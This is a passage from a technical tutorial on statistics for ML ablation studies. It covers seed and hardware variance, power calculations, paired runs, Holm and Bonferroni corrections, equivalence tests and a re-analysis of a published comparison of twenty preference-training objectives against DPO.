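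Take a policy with a 50% win rate and, for illustration, $V_p=0.04$, $V_a=0.12$ and $V_j=0.09$. With 500 prompts and one judgement for each, the standard error is 2.2 points. The team can afford 2,000 judgements and has three ways to use them:

| Use of 2,000 judgements | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| 500 prompts, 1 answer each, 4 judgements per answer | 1.9 points |
| 500 prompts, 4 answers each, 1 judgement per answer | 1.4 points |
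| 2,000 prompts, 1 answer each, 1 judgement per answer | 1.1 points |

Adding new prompts helps most because it reduces every term. A judge that always returns the same verdict on the same answers makes $V_j$ zero, but its verdicts can still be wrong. All of these standard errors describe one trained policy, so they don't include variation between training runs.

### Seeds and hardware in a reward model

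Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, measured the effects of seeds and hardware separately. They trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on the UltraFeedback dataset with five different seeds, and then five more times with the same seed, 42. The table gives the gain on RewardBench 2 over the starting model, in percentage points:

| | Five seeds: mean | Standard deviation | Seed 42 five times: mean | Standard deviation |
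| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 29.8 | 1.1 | 29.2 | 0.4 |
| Focus | 49.5 | 2.9 | 44.4 | 0.6 |
| Safety | 45.3 | 3.6 | 54.6 | 0.6 |
| Ties | 25.3 | 7.2 | 25.2 | 0.8 |

Runs with different seeds also differ because of the hardware, so the standard deviation of 1.1 points includes both seed and hardware noise. Variances add, and $0.4^2/1.1^2$ is 0.13, so hardware accounts for roughly an eighth of the overall variance. On Ties, the subset of questions with several correct answers, hardware accounts for about 1%.

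The safety results show why repeating one seed is no substitute for using several. The five repeats agree closely with one another, but their average is 9.3 points above the average over seeds. A team that had used only seed 42 would have seen a very stable result and not known that it was unusually high. (No member of a group of five can lie 9.3 points from the group's mean if the standard deviation is 3.6, so seed 42 was evidently not among the five seeds, or something else differed.)

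The overall score is more stable than any single subset's score because it averages six of them. A claim about one subset therefore needs that subset's own standard deviation.

DPO's average over four benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across seeds and 0.4 across repeats of one seed, so changing the seed added nothing detectable to the hardware noise. SimPO, trained with five seeds, had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the same average. Even with so few runs, a fivefold difference in standard deviation is unlikely to be due to chance, so a team can't assume that the noise measured for one algorithm applies to another.

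### The seed calculation

Suppose a team trains the full and the ablated system three times each, and single runs of both have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, as in the overall scores above. The standard error of the margin is

$$1.1\times\sqrt{\tfrac13+\tfrac13} \approx 0.9 \text{ points}$$

For a 95% interval, the standard error has to be multiplied by more than the usual 1.96 here, because the standard deviation is estimated from only six runs. With six runs and two estimated means, the t-distribution has four degrees of freedom and gives a multiplier of 2.78, so the interval is ±2.5 points. On Ties, where the standard deviation is 7.2, it would be ±16 points.

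The interval describes a margin the team has already measured. To plan an experiment, it needs the power, which is the probability that the experiment will find a true difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs per variant is approximately

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the true difference. With $\sigma=1.1$ and $\Delta=1$, this gives 19, and the t-distribution raises it to about 20. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the number of runs.

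The same calculation in reverse gives the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference that a design would find with 80% probability:

| Runs per variant | 95% interval | Minimum detectable difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | ±2.5 | 3.4 |
| 5 | ±1.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | ±1.0 | 1.5 |
| 20 | ±0.7 | 1.0 |

With three runs per variant, a true difference of 1 point would reach significance only about one time in seven. When it did, the measured margin would typically be 2 points or more, so significant results from small experiments tend to overstate the effect. If the difference is not significant, the team can rule out only effects outside the interval, which with three runs can still include a gain of 2 points from the component.

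Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference of 2 points on RewardBench 2 as significant. That is nearly twice the standard deviation of one run, but a margin involves two runs. If each variant has one run, the margin's standard deviation is $1.1\times\sqrt2$, or 1.6 points, and two identical systems would differ by at least 2 points about 20% of the time. A threshold of 3 points would bring this down to about 5%. (A table with many comparisons needs a stricter threshold still.)

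More seeds can't compensate for a small test set. Combining the standard error of 0.9 for seeds with the 1.0 for test pairs gives $\sqrt{0.9^2+1.0^2}$, or about 1.3 points. This slightly overstates the total, because both figures include random changes on individual pairs. With 20 runs per variant, the standard error for seeds falls to 0.35, and beyond that, adding test pairs would help the team more than adding runs.

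### Two identical algorithms with a significant difference

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, ran the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, from the same code, in two sets of five seeds on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. They then compared the two sets as if they came from different algorithms. A standard test gave a p-value of 0.031, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur in about 3% of experiments comparing equally good algorithms. Most researchers would have reported that one algorithm was better.

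They used Welch's t-test, which allows the two variants to have different standard deviations, as DPO and SimPO do. It divides the margin by its standard error,

$$t = \frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}$$

and adjusts the degrees of freedom to the two standard deviations. In a second example, with two algorithms that really were different, five seeds each gave mean returns of 4,905 and 3,523 and standard deviations of 990 and 1,341. The margin is 1,382, its standard error is 745 and $t$ is 1.85. The p-value was 0.1, so the test found no significant difference. But if the true difference was as large as the measured one, five seeds had a 51% chance of missing it. Ten seeds would reduce that to 19%, and when Colas and colleagues ran ten, the difference was significant.

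A team should fix the number of runs before it sees the results. If it keeps adding runs until the margin becomes significant, it will eventually report an effect for many components that have none.

To check how often the tests give false alarms, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly compared two groups drawn at random from them. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test, which resamples the observed scores, gave false alarms about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's test gave them slightly more than 5% of the time. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

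Planning the number of runs is also unreliable if the standard deviation comes from a small pilot. Five runs can easily underestimate it by 40%, an error that reduces the recommended number of runs from 17 to 7 in one of their calculations. They suggest a pilot of at least 20 runs, which is realistic for a simulated robot but rarely for a large reward model. A team that can't run that many could repeat its calculation with a standard deviation one and a half times as large and check whether the conclusion still holds.

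### Pairing runs by seed

If both variants train with the same seeds, the team can subtract their scores seed by seed. Take these invented accuracies:

| Seed | Full system | Ablated system | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72.0 | 71.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 71.4 | 70.6 | 0.8 |

The average difference is 0.9 points. Each system's scores vary by about a point, so an unpaired analysis gives an interval of ±2.3 points. The differences between paired runs vary by only 0.15 points, so a paired analysis gives an interval of ±0.4 points.

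The benefit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two variants' scores across seeds. With $n$ seeds, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs the team needs, but pairing also leaves fewer degrees of freedom. With three seeds, the degrees of freedom fall from four to two and the multiplier rises from 2.78 to 4.30, so pairing narrows the interval only if $\rho$ is above about 0.58. With ten seeds, $\rho$ only needs to be above about 0.14.

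A shared seed produces a correlation only if it fixes the same random choices in both variants. Removing a loss term usually leaves the order of the training pairs and the initial weights unchanged. Removing a fifth of the pairs changes the whole order, so the two variants' runs with seed 1 have little in common. A team should also check that changing the seed changes the training run.

### Repeating the right stage

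A preference-learning system usually has several random stages. Suppose a team trains one reward model per variant and then five policies against each. The five policies share any flaw of their reward model, so training more of them doesn't reduce the noise from the reward model's seed. With $R$ reward models and $p$ policies for each, the variance of a variant's average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{RM}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{policy}}^2}{Rp}$$

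Each repetition should generally start at the earliest random stage that the component can affect. For an ablation of the reward model, training five reward models with one policy each is therefore better than training one reward model with five policies.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* uses an ensemble of small networks to estimate the quality of 30 candidate answers to each prompt, and a selection rule then picks two for annotation. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five seeds, the standard deviation on RewardBench 2 was 1.1 points for DeltaUCB, which has no random element, and 2.5 points for DRTS, which samples randomly according to the uncertainty in the estimates.

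These repetitions also cast doubt on one of the paper's main results. In its main comparison, DeltaUCB gained 33.9 points over the starting model and random selection gained 27.8, a margin of 6.1. Over the five repetitions, DeltaUCB gained only 28.2 on average, almost the same as random selection had. The main result is about five standard deviations above that average, so an unusual seed probably doesn't explain the difference. The researchers tuned the selection rules separately for reward models and for DPO, so the repetitions may have used different settings from the main comparison. To find out whether the margin holds, they would need to repeat both selection methods with the main comparison's settings.

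### Scores that vary more than preferences

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models under identical conditions and compared their scores on the same answers, on a scale from 1 to 20. For each test pair they calculated the variance across the ten models, both for the score of the preferred answer and for the reward margin. These are averages over the pairs:

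| Type of pair | Variance of the score | Variance of the reward margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Difficult chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The scores vary considerably, with a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2. Much of this variation doesn't affect preferences, because shifts common to both answers cancel out. The reward margins hardly vary on reasoning pairs. If the scores of preferred and rejected answers have equal variance, their correlation across models is about 0.99 on reasoning pairs and 0.72 on chat pairs.

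The remaining variation can change which answer a model prefers when the two answers have similar rewards. The median variance of the reward margin on chat pairs is 1.38, a standard deviation of about 1.2. If the average margin on a pair with that variance is 1 point and the variation is roughly normal, about one retrained model in five would prefer the other answer.

A related paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), describes ten reward models, probably the same ones, that all started from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google language model. Models with a common starting point can share its errors, so their disagreement measures the noise of retraining but not the uncertainty from the choice of base model.

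The 2025 paper also tests whether a component makes results more consistent, which is a different question from whether it raises the average. The component is a penalty that keeps the policy closer to its starting point where the reward estimates are uncertain. For each combination of language model and reward model, the researchers trained eighty policies with the penalty and eighty without it, and found consistently lower variance with it. They needed this many runs because with only five per variant, the variance ratio would have to exceed 9.6 to be significant, whereas a ratio of about 1.6 is enough with eighty.

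### A training run that fails

All these formulas work best if the results cluster around a mean. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, report a case in which they don't. They fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek, using supervised examples rather than preferences. After several weeks of comparing training data and methods, they retrained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter model with only the seed changed:

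| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training method they had interpreted, so they withdrew five conclusions. The error bar from the 1,000 test questions was ±3.4 points, so they estimated that training caused about twice as much variation as sampling the test. They would have needed about 11 runs per variant to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, at 90% power, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points.

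Those numbers are rough because the standard deviation of 4.4 points comes from three runs, and its 95% interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7. The scores also look more like two good runs and one failure than like scatter around a mean. If a third of all runs failed this way, single runs of two identical systems would differ by about 8 points 44% of the time. However, one failure in three runs is compatible with any true failure rate between 1% and 91%. A team in this position should publish every run and consider whether its component changes how often runs fail, since the average combines the failure rate with the quality of successful runs.

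Accuracy and the share of answers in the wrong format varied widely between seeds, but the models reasoned in Greek in all three runs, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. An ablation that measured the language or length of the reasoning would need far fewer runs.

An average over two seeds can hide a failed run. In *CaveBench*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can infer hidden physical causes from images. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model, then trained it further with preference methods. On the 200 longest questions, SimPO averaged 31.8% over two seeds and DPO scored 30.5%. SimPO's average, 127 correct answers out of 400, could come from runs of 31.5% and 32.0% or from runs of 25.0% and 38.5%. Pooling the 400 answers gives a standard error of 2.3 points in both cases, because the calculation doesn't account for which run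 each answer came from.

Two runs give one degree of freedom, so the 95% interval for their mean extends 6.4 times the gap between them in each direction. Their combined total of 127 is odd, so the runs must differ by at least one question, or half a point. The interval is therefore at least ±3.2 points, which is more than SimPO's lead of 1.3 points.

### Margins that exceed the noise

Some margins are large enough to survive all of this. One selection rule in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, DeltaQwen, always pairs the answers of the same two models, one large and one small. Reward models trained on these pairs gained 10.0 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 27.8 for randomly selected pairs. Even if single runs have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the highest in the repetitions, the margin of 17.8 is five standard errors. One run of each is enough to conclude that this choice of data harms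 the reward model. (With DPO, the same data produced the best average of all the selection rules.)

A component that acts directly on the measured outcome is also likely to produce a large margin. Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Candour*, trained language models to tell each user only what that person's role permits. The reward includes a penalty for leaks, which a judge model identifies by comparing the answer with a list of facts the user may not receive. The penalty is greater for exact disclosure than for a paraphrase or approximation. Their full method gave an appropriate level of disclosure in 53% to 90% of cases, compared with 7% to 51% for the baselines. This compares whole methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

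Suppose a team removed the penalty and the share of answers with leaks rose from 10% to 30%. Even with a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs, as in the Greek study, three runs per variant would give an interval of ±10 points, so the 20-point rise would be well outside the noise. The team should count leaks with a different judge from the one used in training. A model trained against one judge may learn to leak in ways that judge misses, and running more seeds would not correct the error.

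A moderate margin can also be convincing if it recurs in many training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found two effects of 6.9 points. One was a drop in accuracy after they trained a model to match the language of the question, which they didn't interpret because it came from a single run. The other was the effect of a second phase of training, which they estimated from 15 separately trained models. In a permutation test, they randomly reassigned these models to the two groups many times, and only 0.08% of the reassignments produced a difference at least as large as the real one.

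## Reading a table with many comparisons and few runs

For two single runs on RewardBench 2, a threshold of 3 points keeps the rate of false alarms near 5%. That rate applies to one comparison, and an ablation table usually contains many. If none of the components has any effect, the probability that at least one of $m$ independent comparisons is significant at the 5% level is $1-0.95^m$:

| Comparisons | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
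| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one false positive | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

Four removals measured on five benchmarks already make 20 comparisons.

The comparisons in an ablation table are rarely independent, because every variant is compared with the same full system. If all systems have equally many runs, ten such comparisons give at least one false positive about 29% of the time, instead of the 40% expected from independent comparisons. But the false positives tend to occur together, because if the full system happened to get good seeds, every component looks useful. Extra runs of the full system therefore improve every comparison. With 25 runs and four ablated variants, nine runs of the full system and four of each variant give every margin about 10% less variance than five runs of each system.

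### The best of ten equal variants

Suppose a team trains ten variants once each and reports the best. If all ten are equally good and single runs have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the best score will on average lie 1.54 standard deviations, or 1.7 points, above the variants' true accuracy. Averaging several runs per variant reduces this bias but doesn't remove it:

| Variants tried | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
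| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias of the best score, one run each | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Bias of the best score, three runs each | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The remedy is to retrain both the winner and the baseline with new seeds and evaluate them on unused test data. This removes any advantage the winner got from lucky training runs or test items. The team then reports only the margin from the new runs.

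In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a robot policy with frozen weights in simulation. When the robot arm stalls, a small trained network, the corrector, takes over for 40 steps and then hands control back. On 768 pairs of development episodes, correction raised the success rate by 6.9 percentage points. The researchers had used development episodes to choose several settings, so they repeated the test on 3,888 new pairs without changing anything, and the gain shrank to 3.9 points.

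In the other case, a retrained version of the corrector gained 11.4 points on the first 324 pairs of one task. The researchers then ran it on two further sets of 324 pairs, where it gained 3.1 and 2.8 points, neither significant. Pooling all three sets gives a gain of 5.8 points with a p-value of 0.001, but that average includes the result that prompted the follow-up. The best estimate is therefore the average of the two new sets, about 3 points.

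### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

A correction for multiple comparisons makes each test stricter to keep the chance of any false positive in the whole group at 5%. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing 5% by the number of tests. For ten comparisons between single runs, it raises the RewardBench 2 threshold from 3 points to about 4.4.

The Holm correction gives the same protection and finds at least as many effects. The team sorts its $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with

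$$\frac{0.05}{m-k+1}$$

It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and that result and all later ones count as not significant. Take these invented results for five removals:

| Removed component | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant under |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | Both |
| Label filter | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | Holm only |
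| Strength weights | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | Neither |
| Dropout | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.025 | Neither |
| Second pass through the data | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | Neither |

Without a correction, four of the five removals would count as significant. The p-value for removing dropout is below its own Holm threshold, but the procedure stops at the strength weights, so the dropout result does not count as significant.

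A third option, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results instead of the chance of having any. Here it would accept the first four. That can be reasonable for a long list of candidates that the team will test again, but less so for a final claim. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compared such rules on audits of language models for bias against combinations of personal attributes, using datasets with known true effects. Holm and Bonferroni flagged almost the same combinations. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the real effects, but a much smaller share of its flags was correct. Two simpler rules, which judged each combination without testing for an interaction, produced a false positive in every dataset that contained no effect.

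### Which tests belong together

A correction needs a defined group of tests, usually called a family. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) grouped all the named comparisons for each experiment and outcome into one family, with families of 5, 10 and 15 tests in three of its experiments. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* also corrected within families, but did not correct a test that belonged to no family.

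A single comparison needs no correction if the team named it as the main one before seeing any results. Krishnamachari advises researchers to declare this comparison in advance and to correct the rest. Retesting a winner with new seeds also needs no correction, because by then only one comparison is left. A comparison that the team picked from a finished table because it looked interesting does need correction, even if the paper prints no others.

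Whether a correction for multiple comparisons is needed also depends on the claim. The claim that the ensemble helps on at least one of five benchmarks needs a correction, because a false positive on any of them would appear to support it. The claim that the ensemble helps on all five doesn't, because it would be wrongly accepted only if there were a false positive on every benchmark where the ensemble has no effect.

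Corrections can also impose a minimum size on an experiment. *Refit the Probe* (2026) deleted directions from the internal activity of trained networks and compared the damage with that from 500 random directions. The p-value in such a test is

$$p = \frac{n_{\ge}+1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the number of random directions and $n_{\ge}$ is how many of them did at least as much damage. With $N=500$ it can't fall below 0.002, which is low enough to survive a Holm correction over the paper's eight main tests. With 100 random directions the minimum would be 0.0099, and eight times that is 0.079. No ablation could then have been significant after correction unless some other test in the family had a smaller p-value, which was impossible.

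### Equivalence with a margin fixed in advance

A non-significant result supports the statement "we detected no significant difference", but it does not show that the component has no effect. With only three runs per variant, the true effect could still be 2 points, as the previous section showed.

To support the second kind of claim, a team can run an equivalence test. Before the experiment, it sets a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference it is willing to ignore. It calls two variants equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. This corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the range. Krishnamachari uses the stricter 95% interval and recommends basing the margin on something substantive, such as a known level of noise.

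Showing that two variants are equivalent takes many runs. With three runs per variant and a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the 90% interval for the difference between them is ±1.9 points, so the team can't show equivalence within 1 point whatever difference it measures. It would need about 22 runs per variant to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the component has no effect.

Sheng and colleagues applied an equivalence test to their ablations, with a margin of ±5 percentage points. Their corrector had learned from 87 rescues, which are cases where a planner with full knowledge of the simulation saved a failing attempt. An admission step had selected these from 175 by checking that the robot would probably not have recovered by itself. In use, a monitor watches for stalls and triggers the corrector. The table gives the change in success rate, with 95% intervals, for all three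 tasks in the ablation study together and for one of them, in which the robot hits a block with a hammer:

| Ablation | Three tasks | Hammer task | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 175 rescues | −1.0 [−3.6, 1.5] | −1.1 [−6.0, 3.9] | Equivalent |
| 87 random rescues, first draw | −2.5 [−5.1, 0.1] | −4.2 [−9.3, 0.9] | Equivalent |
| 87 random rescues, second draw | −1.8 [−4.3, 0.7] | 0.3 [−4.3, 4.9] | Equivalent |
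| Timer instead of monitor | −2.2 [−4.6, 0.3] | −2.0 [−6.8, 2.9] | Equivalent |
| Only the planner's first method | −2.4 [−5.0, 0.3] | −4.3 [−9.6, 0.9] | Equivalent |
| 20 steps of correction, not 40 | −1.5 [−4.1, 1.1] | −5.4 [−10.6, −0.2] | Equivalent |
| 80 steps of correction, not 40 | −4.2 [−6.8, −1.5] | −3.5 [−8.6, 1.4] | Worse |
| Training on four tasks, not three | −3.2 [−5.8, −0.6] | −7.6 [−12.7, −2.5] | Worse |

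A change can count as "equivalent" here and still have an effect. For the timer and the first random draw, the 90% interval lies inside the margin but excludes zero, so these changes probably do some harm, though no more than a few points. Sheng and colleagues read these results the same way. Under Krishnamachari's stricter rule, the first random draw would no longer count as equivalent, because its 95% interval extends to −5.1.

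The equivalence margin is also wide compared with the effect of correction. In the main experiment, correction had a detectable effect only on the hammer task, where it raised the success rate by 13.5 points. An ablation that removed this entire gain and changed nothing else would lower the three-task average by only 4.5 points, which is less than the margin. The researchers claimed equivalence only for the average, and this does not rule out large losses on the hammer task, where the intervals for four of the six "equivalent" changes include a loss of more than half the gain.

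They made no correction for multiple comparisons and warn that the equivalence verdicts might not hold under one. A rough calculation from the published intervals supports this. With a Bonferroni correction for eight verdicts, only about half of the six equivalence verdicts would remain, and only one of the two "worse" verdicts would, the one for 80 steps.

A simple script that moves the arm back to an earlier position helped about as much as the learned corrector. The researchers applied the same rule to this more surprising result. Only one of the four intervals for the difference between the corrector and a timer-triggered script lay inside the margin, so they reported "no difference detected" and did not claim equivalence.

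### Ranking components by the size of the drop

Readers often take the component whose removal causes the largest drop in score to be the most important. Woo, Lee and Huang (2026), in *YouRA*, tested whether their own ablations could support such a ranking. YouRA is a system of language models that plans experiments, runs them and writes a paper. The researchers removed four components in turn and ran each version on 30 combinations of ten research tasks and three language models. Four judge models scored each paper from 1 to 10.

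| Removed component | Average drop | Holm-corrected p | Full system better / worse / tied | Drop with Sonnet 4.5 / Opus 4.5 / Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to external tools | 1.13 | <0.001 | 20 / 5 / 5 | 1.38 / 1.40 / 0.63 |
| Permanent record of hypotheses and evidence | 1.13 | 0.004 | 22 / 8 / 0 | 1.32 / 1.12 / 0.95 |
| Separate controller | 1.12 | 0.003 | 22 / 6 / 2 | 1.82 / 1.20 / 0.35 |
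| Redesign after failures | 0.87 | 0.007 | 17 / 11 / 2 | 1.13 / 0.85 / 0.63 |

All four removals lowered the average score significantly. It is tempting to add that redesign after failures matters least, but that is a claim about the difference between two drops, and it needs its own test. The full system cancels out of this difference:

$$(y_{\text{full}}-y_{-A})-(y_{\text{full}}-y_{-B}) = y_{-B}-y_{-A}$$

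Here $y_{-A}$ is the score without component A. Comparing two drops therefore amounts to comparing the two ablated systems with each other.

Woo and colleagues made all six such comparisons, and every Holm-corrected p-value was 1.000. No difference was significant even before correction, when the smallest p-value was 0.169, for tools against redesign. The data also don't show that the components are equally important, because the interval for the difference between tools and redesign runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7 points, and 0.7 would be more than half of the larger drop.

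The other columns give further reasons for caution. The controller has the largest drop with Sonnet 4.5 and the smallest with Sonnet 4.6, but each figure is based on only ten tasks. Without redesign, the score fell in 17 combinations and rose in 11, a split that chance could easily produce (p = 0.345). The average drop is still significant because the falls were larger than the rises, so redesign seems to prevent some bad failures more than it improves the typical paper.

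### One significant result and one non-significant result

A related mistake, already described for the slopes of a stress sweep, is to conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other isn't. Andrew Gelman (2005), in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, gives the example of two independent estimates, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is significant, but their difference of 15 has a standard error of 14.1, so the two estimates don't differ significantly.

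According to *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on the same blog, even p-values as far apart as 0.2 and 0.005 from two identical experiments do not differ reliably. They correspond to effects of 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors. The difference of 1.53 has a standard error of 1.41, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

Suppose accuracy in an ablation falls by 2.7 points without the ensemble and by 1.7 without the label filter, with three runs per system and an interval of ±2.5 points on each drop. Only the first drop is significant, but the two drops are not significantly different from each other. The difference between them is 1.0 point, and its interval is also ±2.5 points because it also compares two systems with three runs each.

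The mistake is common even in papers whose main claim is that two effects differ. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 papers whose titles claimed that an effect differed between males and females. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested each sex separately and inferred a difference from the unequal p-values. Only 48 papers reported a direct comparison that supported the title, and another 18 reported one that was not significant.

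### One model for all levels of a sweep

In a stress sweep, the same mistake takes the form "the component helps at 40% wrong labels but not at 10%". Testing each level separately invites it and also wastes data. Suppose a team runs a system with and without a component at five flip rates, three times each, and single runs again have a standard deviation of 1.1 points:

| Flip rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
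| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap between the variants | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

Each gap has an interval of ±2.5 points, so only the last is significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. A Bonferroni correction for five tests raises that to 0.13, so none of the gaps remains significant.

If the team instead fits one line to all the gaps, the estimated gap grows by 0.74 points for every ten-point rise in the flip rate, with a standard error of 0.28 and a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.3. The growth is significant because all 30 runs contribute to one estimate and the team performs one test instead of five.

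A straight line would be misleading if the gap stayed near zero up to 30% and then jumped. The team should therefore also plot the gap at each level, and add a curved term if the points clearly depart from the line. *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* criticises researchers who report only whether a trend is significant, and not its size and shape.

Sheng and colleagues added noise to the joint angles that the corrector reads and compared each noise level separately with the clean condition. None of the four levels differed significantly from it, although the interval for the highest ended exactly at zero. They reported no detectable decline but did not rule out one of a few points. Fitting all the levels together would have tested for a decline directly.

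Reporting only the noise level with the largest gap exaggerates the effect, just as reporting only the best of ten variants does. If the true gap is 1.0 point at each of five levels and each measured gap has a standard error of 0.9, the largest measured gap will average about 2.0 points. The paper would report about twice the component's true effect and attribute it to a noise level selected by chance.

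### What an ablation table should contain

This invented table has ten runs per system and an equivalence margin of ±1 point, fixed in advance. The full system's accuracy is 72.0%.

| Variant | Runs completed / started | Accuracy | Difference from full system [95% interval] | Holm-corrected p | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ensemble | 10 / 10 | 69.6 | −2.4 [−3.4, −1.4] | <0.001 | Worse |
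| No label filter | 10 / 11 | 70.7 | −1.3 [−2.3, −0.3] | 0.03 | Worse |
| No strength weights | 10 / 10 | 71.8 | −0.2 [−1.2, 0.8] | 0.69 | No difference detected |

The last variant is not equivalent to the full system, because its 90% interval extends to −1.05. The caption should mention that the intervals describe single comparisons, while the p-values account for all three. It should also name the main comparison, the test set and the source of the intervals (seeds or test items).

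Krishnamachari recommends running ablations under the same conditions as the main result, with the same seeds. If the main result covers five benchmarks and ten seeds, an ablation on one benchmark with one seed provides little evidence about it. *Refit the Probe* reports how many seeds each group had, which matters when the groups differ in size, as in its comparison of eight networks with four.

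Readers also need to know how many variants and settings the team tried, including those missing from the table, because the bias in the best score depends on that number. If the team chose the full system for its high score, the 72.0% should come from new runs. Otherwise, luck in the original score will make every removal look harmful.

The second column shows that one run without the label filter failed. Krishnamachari advises researchers to write down their exclusion rule beforehand, never to exclude a run because of its score, and to report results with and without the excluded runs if the difference matters.

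## Checking one published comparison of twenty training objectives

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), Xiaoyi Li compared twenty objectives for training a policy on preference pairs and concluded that none of them beats plain DPO. Li published enough detail for readers to redo much of the statistical analysis, and described a bug in the study's code.

### The comparison

Li used oxRL, a framework that implements 51 training algorithms on shared code, to run all twenty objectives. With each objective, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Instruct version of the Qwen 2.5 language model on synthetic preference pairs for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then measured its accuracy on GSM8K. Li used five seeds for each objective, making 100 runs. These belong to a larger study of about 240 runs, which also covers other algorithms, model sizes and tests.

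The shared code is a real strength, because separate implementations can differ in batching or data preparation as well as in the loss. Li also corrected for multiple tests. These are eight of the twenty results:

| Objective | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
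| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| CPO | 51.43 | 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.219 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| BetaDPO | 45.75 | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.115 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | <0.0001 |

DPO is one of the twenty objectives, which leaves 19 comparisons against it and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/19, or 0.0026. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it did worse. Li concludes that changing the loss is worth about 1 percentage point and that practitioners can safely use DPO.

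### What "none of twenty" can rule out

ORPO's lead of 4.12 points would count as significant in a single test, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. It would have needed a lead of about 6.3 points to pass the corrected threshold with the same variation between runs. The milder Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections also leave only SimPO significant.

Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect effects of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations, but this is far too optimistic. With five runs per objective and a significance threshold of 0.0026, 80% power requires a true difference of about 3.4 standard deviations, which is nearly 8 points at DPO's standard deviation of 2.27. A true difference of 0.8 standard deviations would reach significance only about 2% of the time, and detecting it with 80% power would take nearly 50 runs per objective. Li's figures also imply a standard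 deviation of 1.25 points, but only ORPO and IPO varied less than that.

The null result makes a gain well above 8 points unlikely for any of these objectives at the settings Li used, but smaller gains remain possible. CPO's measured lead of 1.67 points, for instance, has a 95% interval from about −1.2 to 4.6 even without a correction. DPO remains a reasonable default because no alternative has clearly beaten it here, but this doesn't show that the choice of loss hardly matters.

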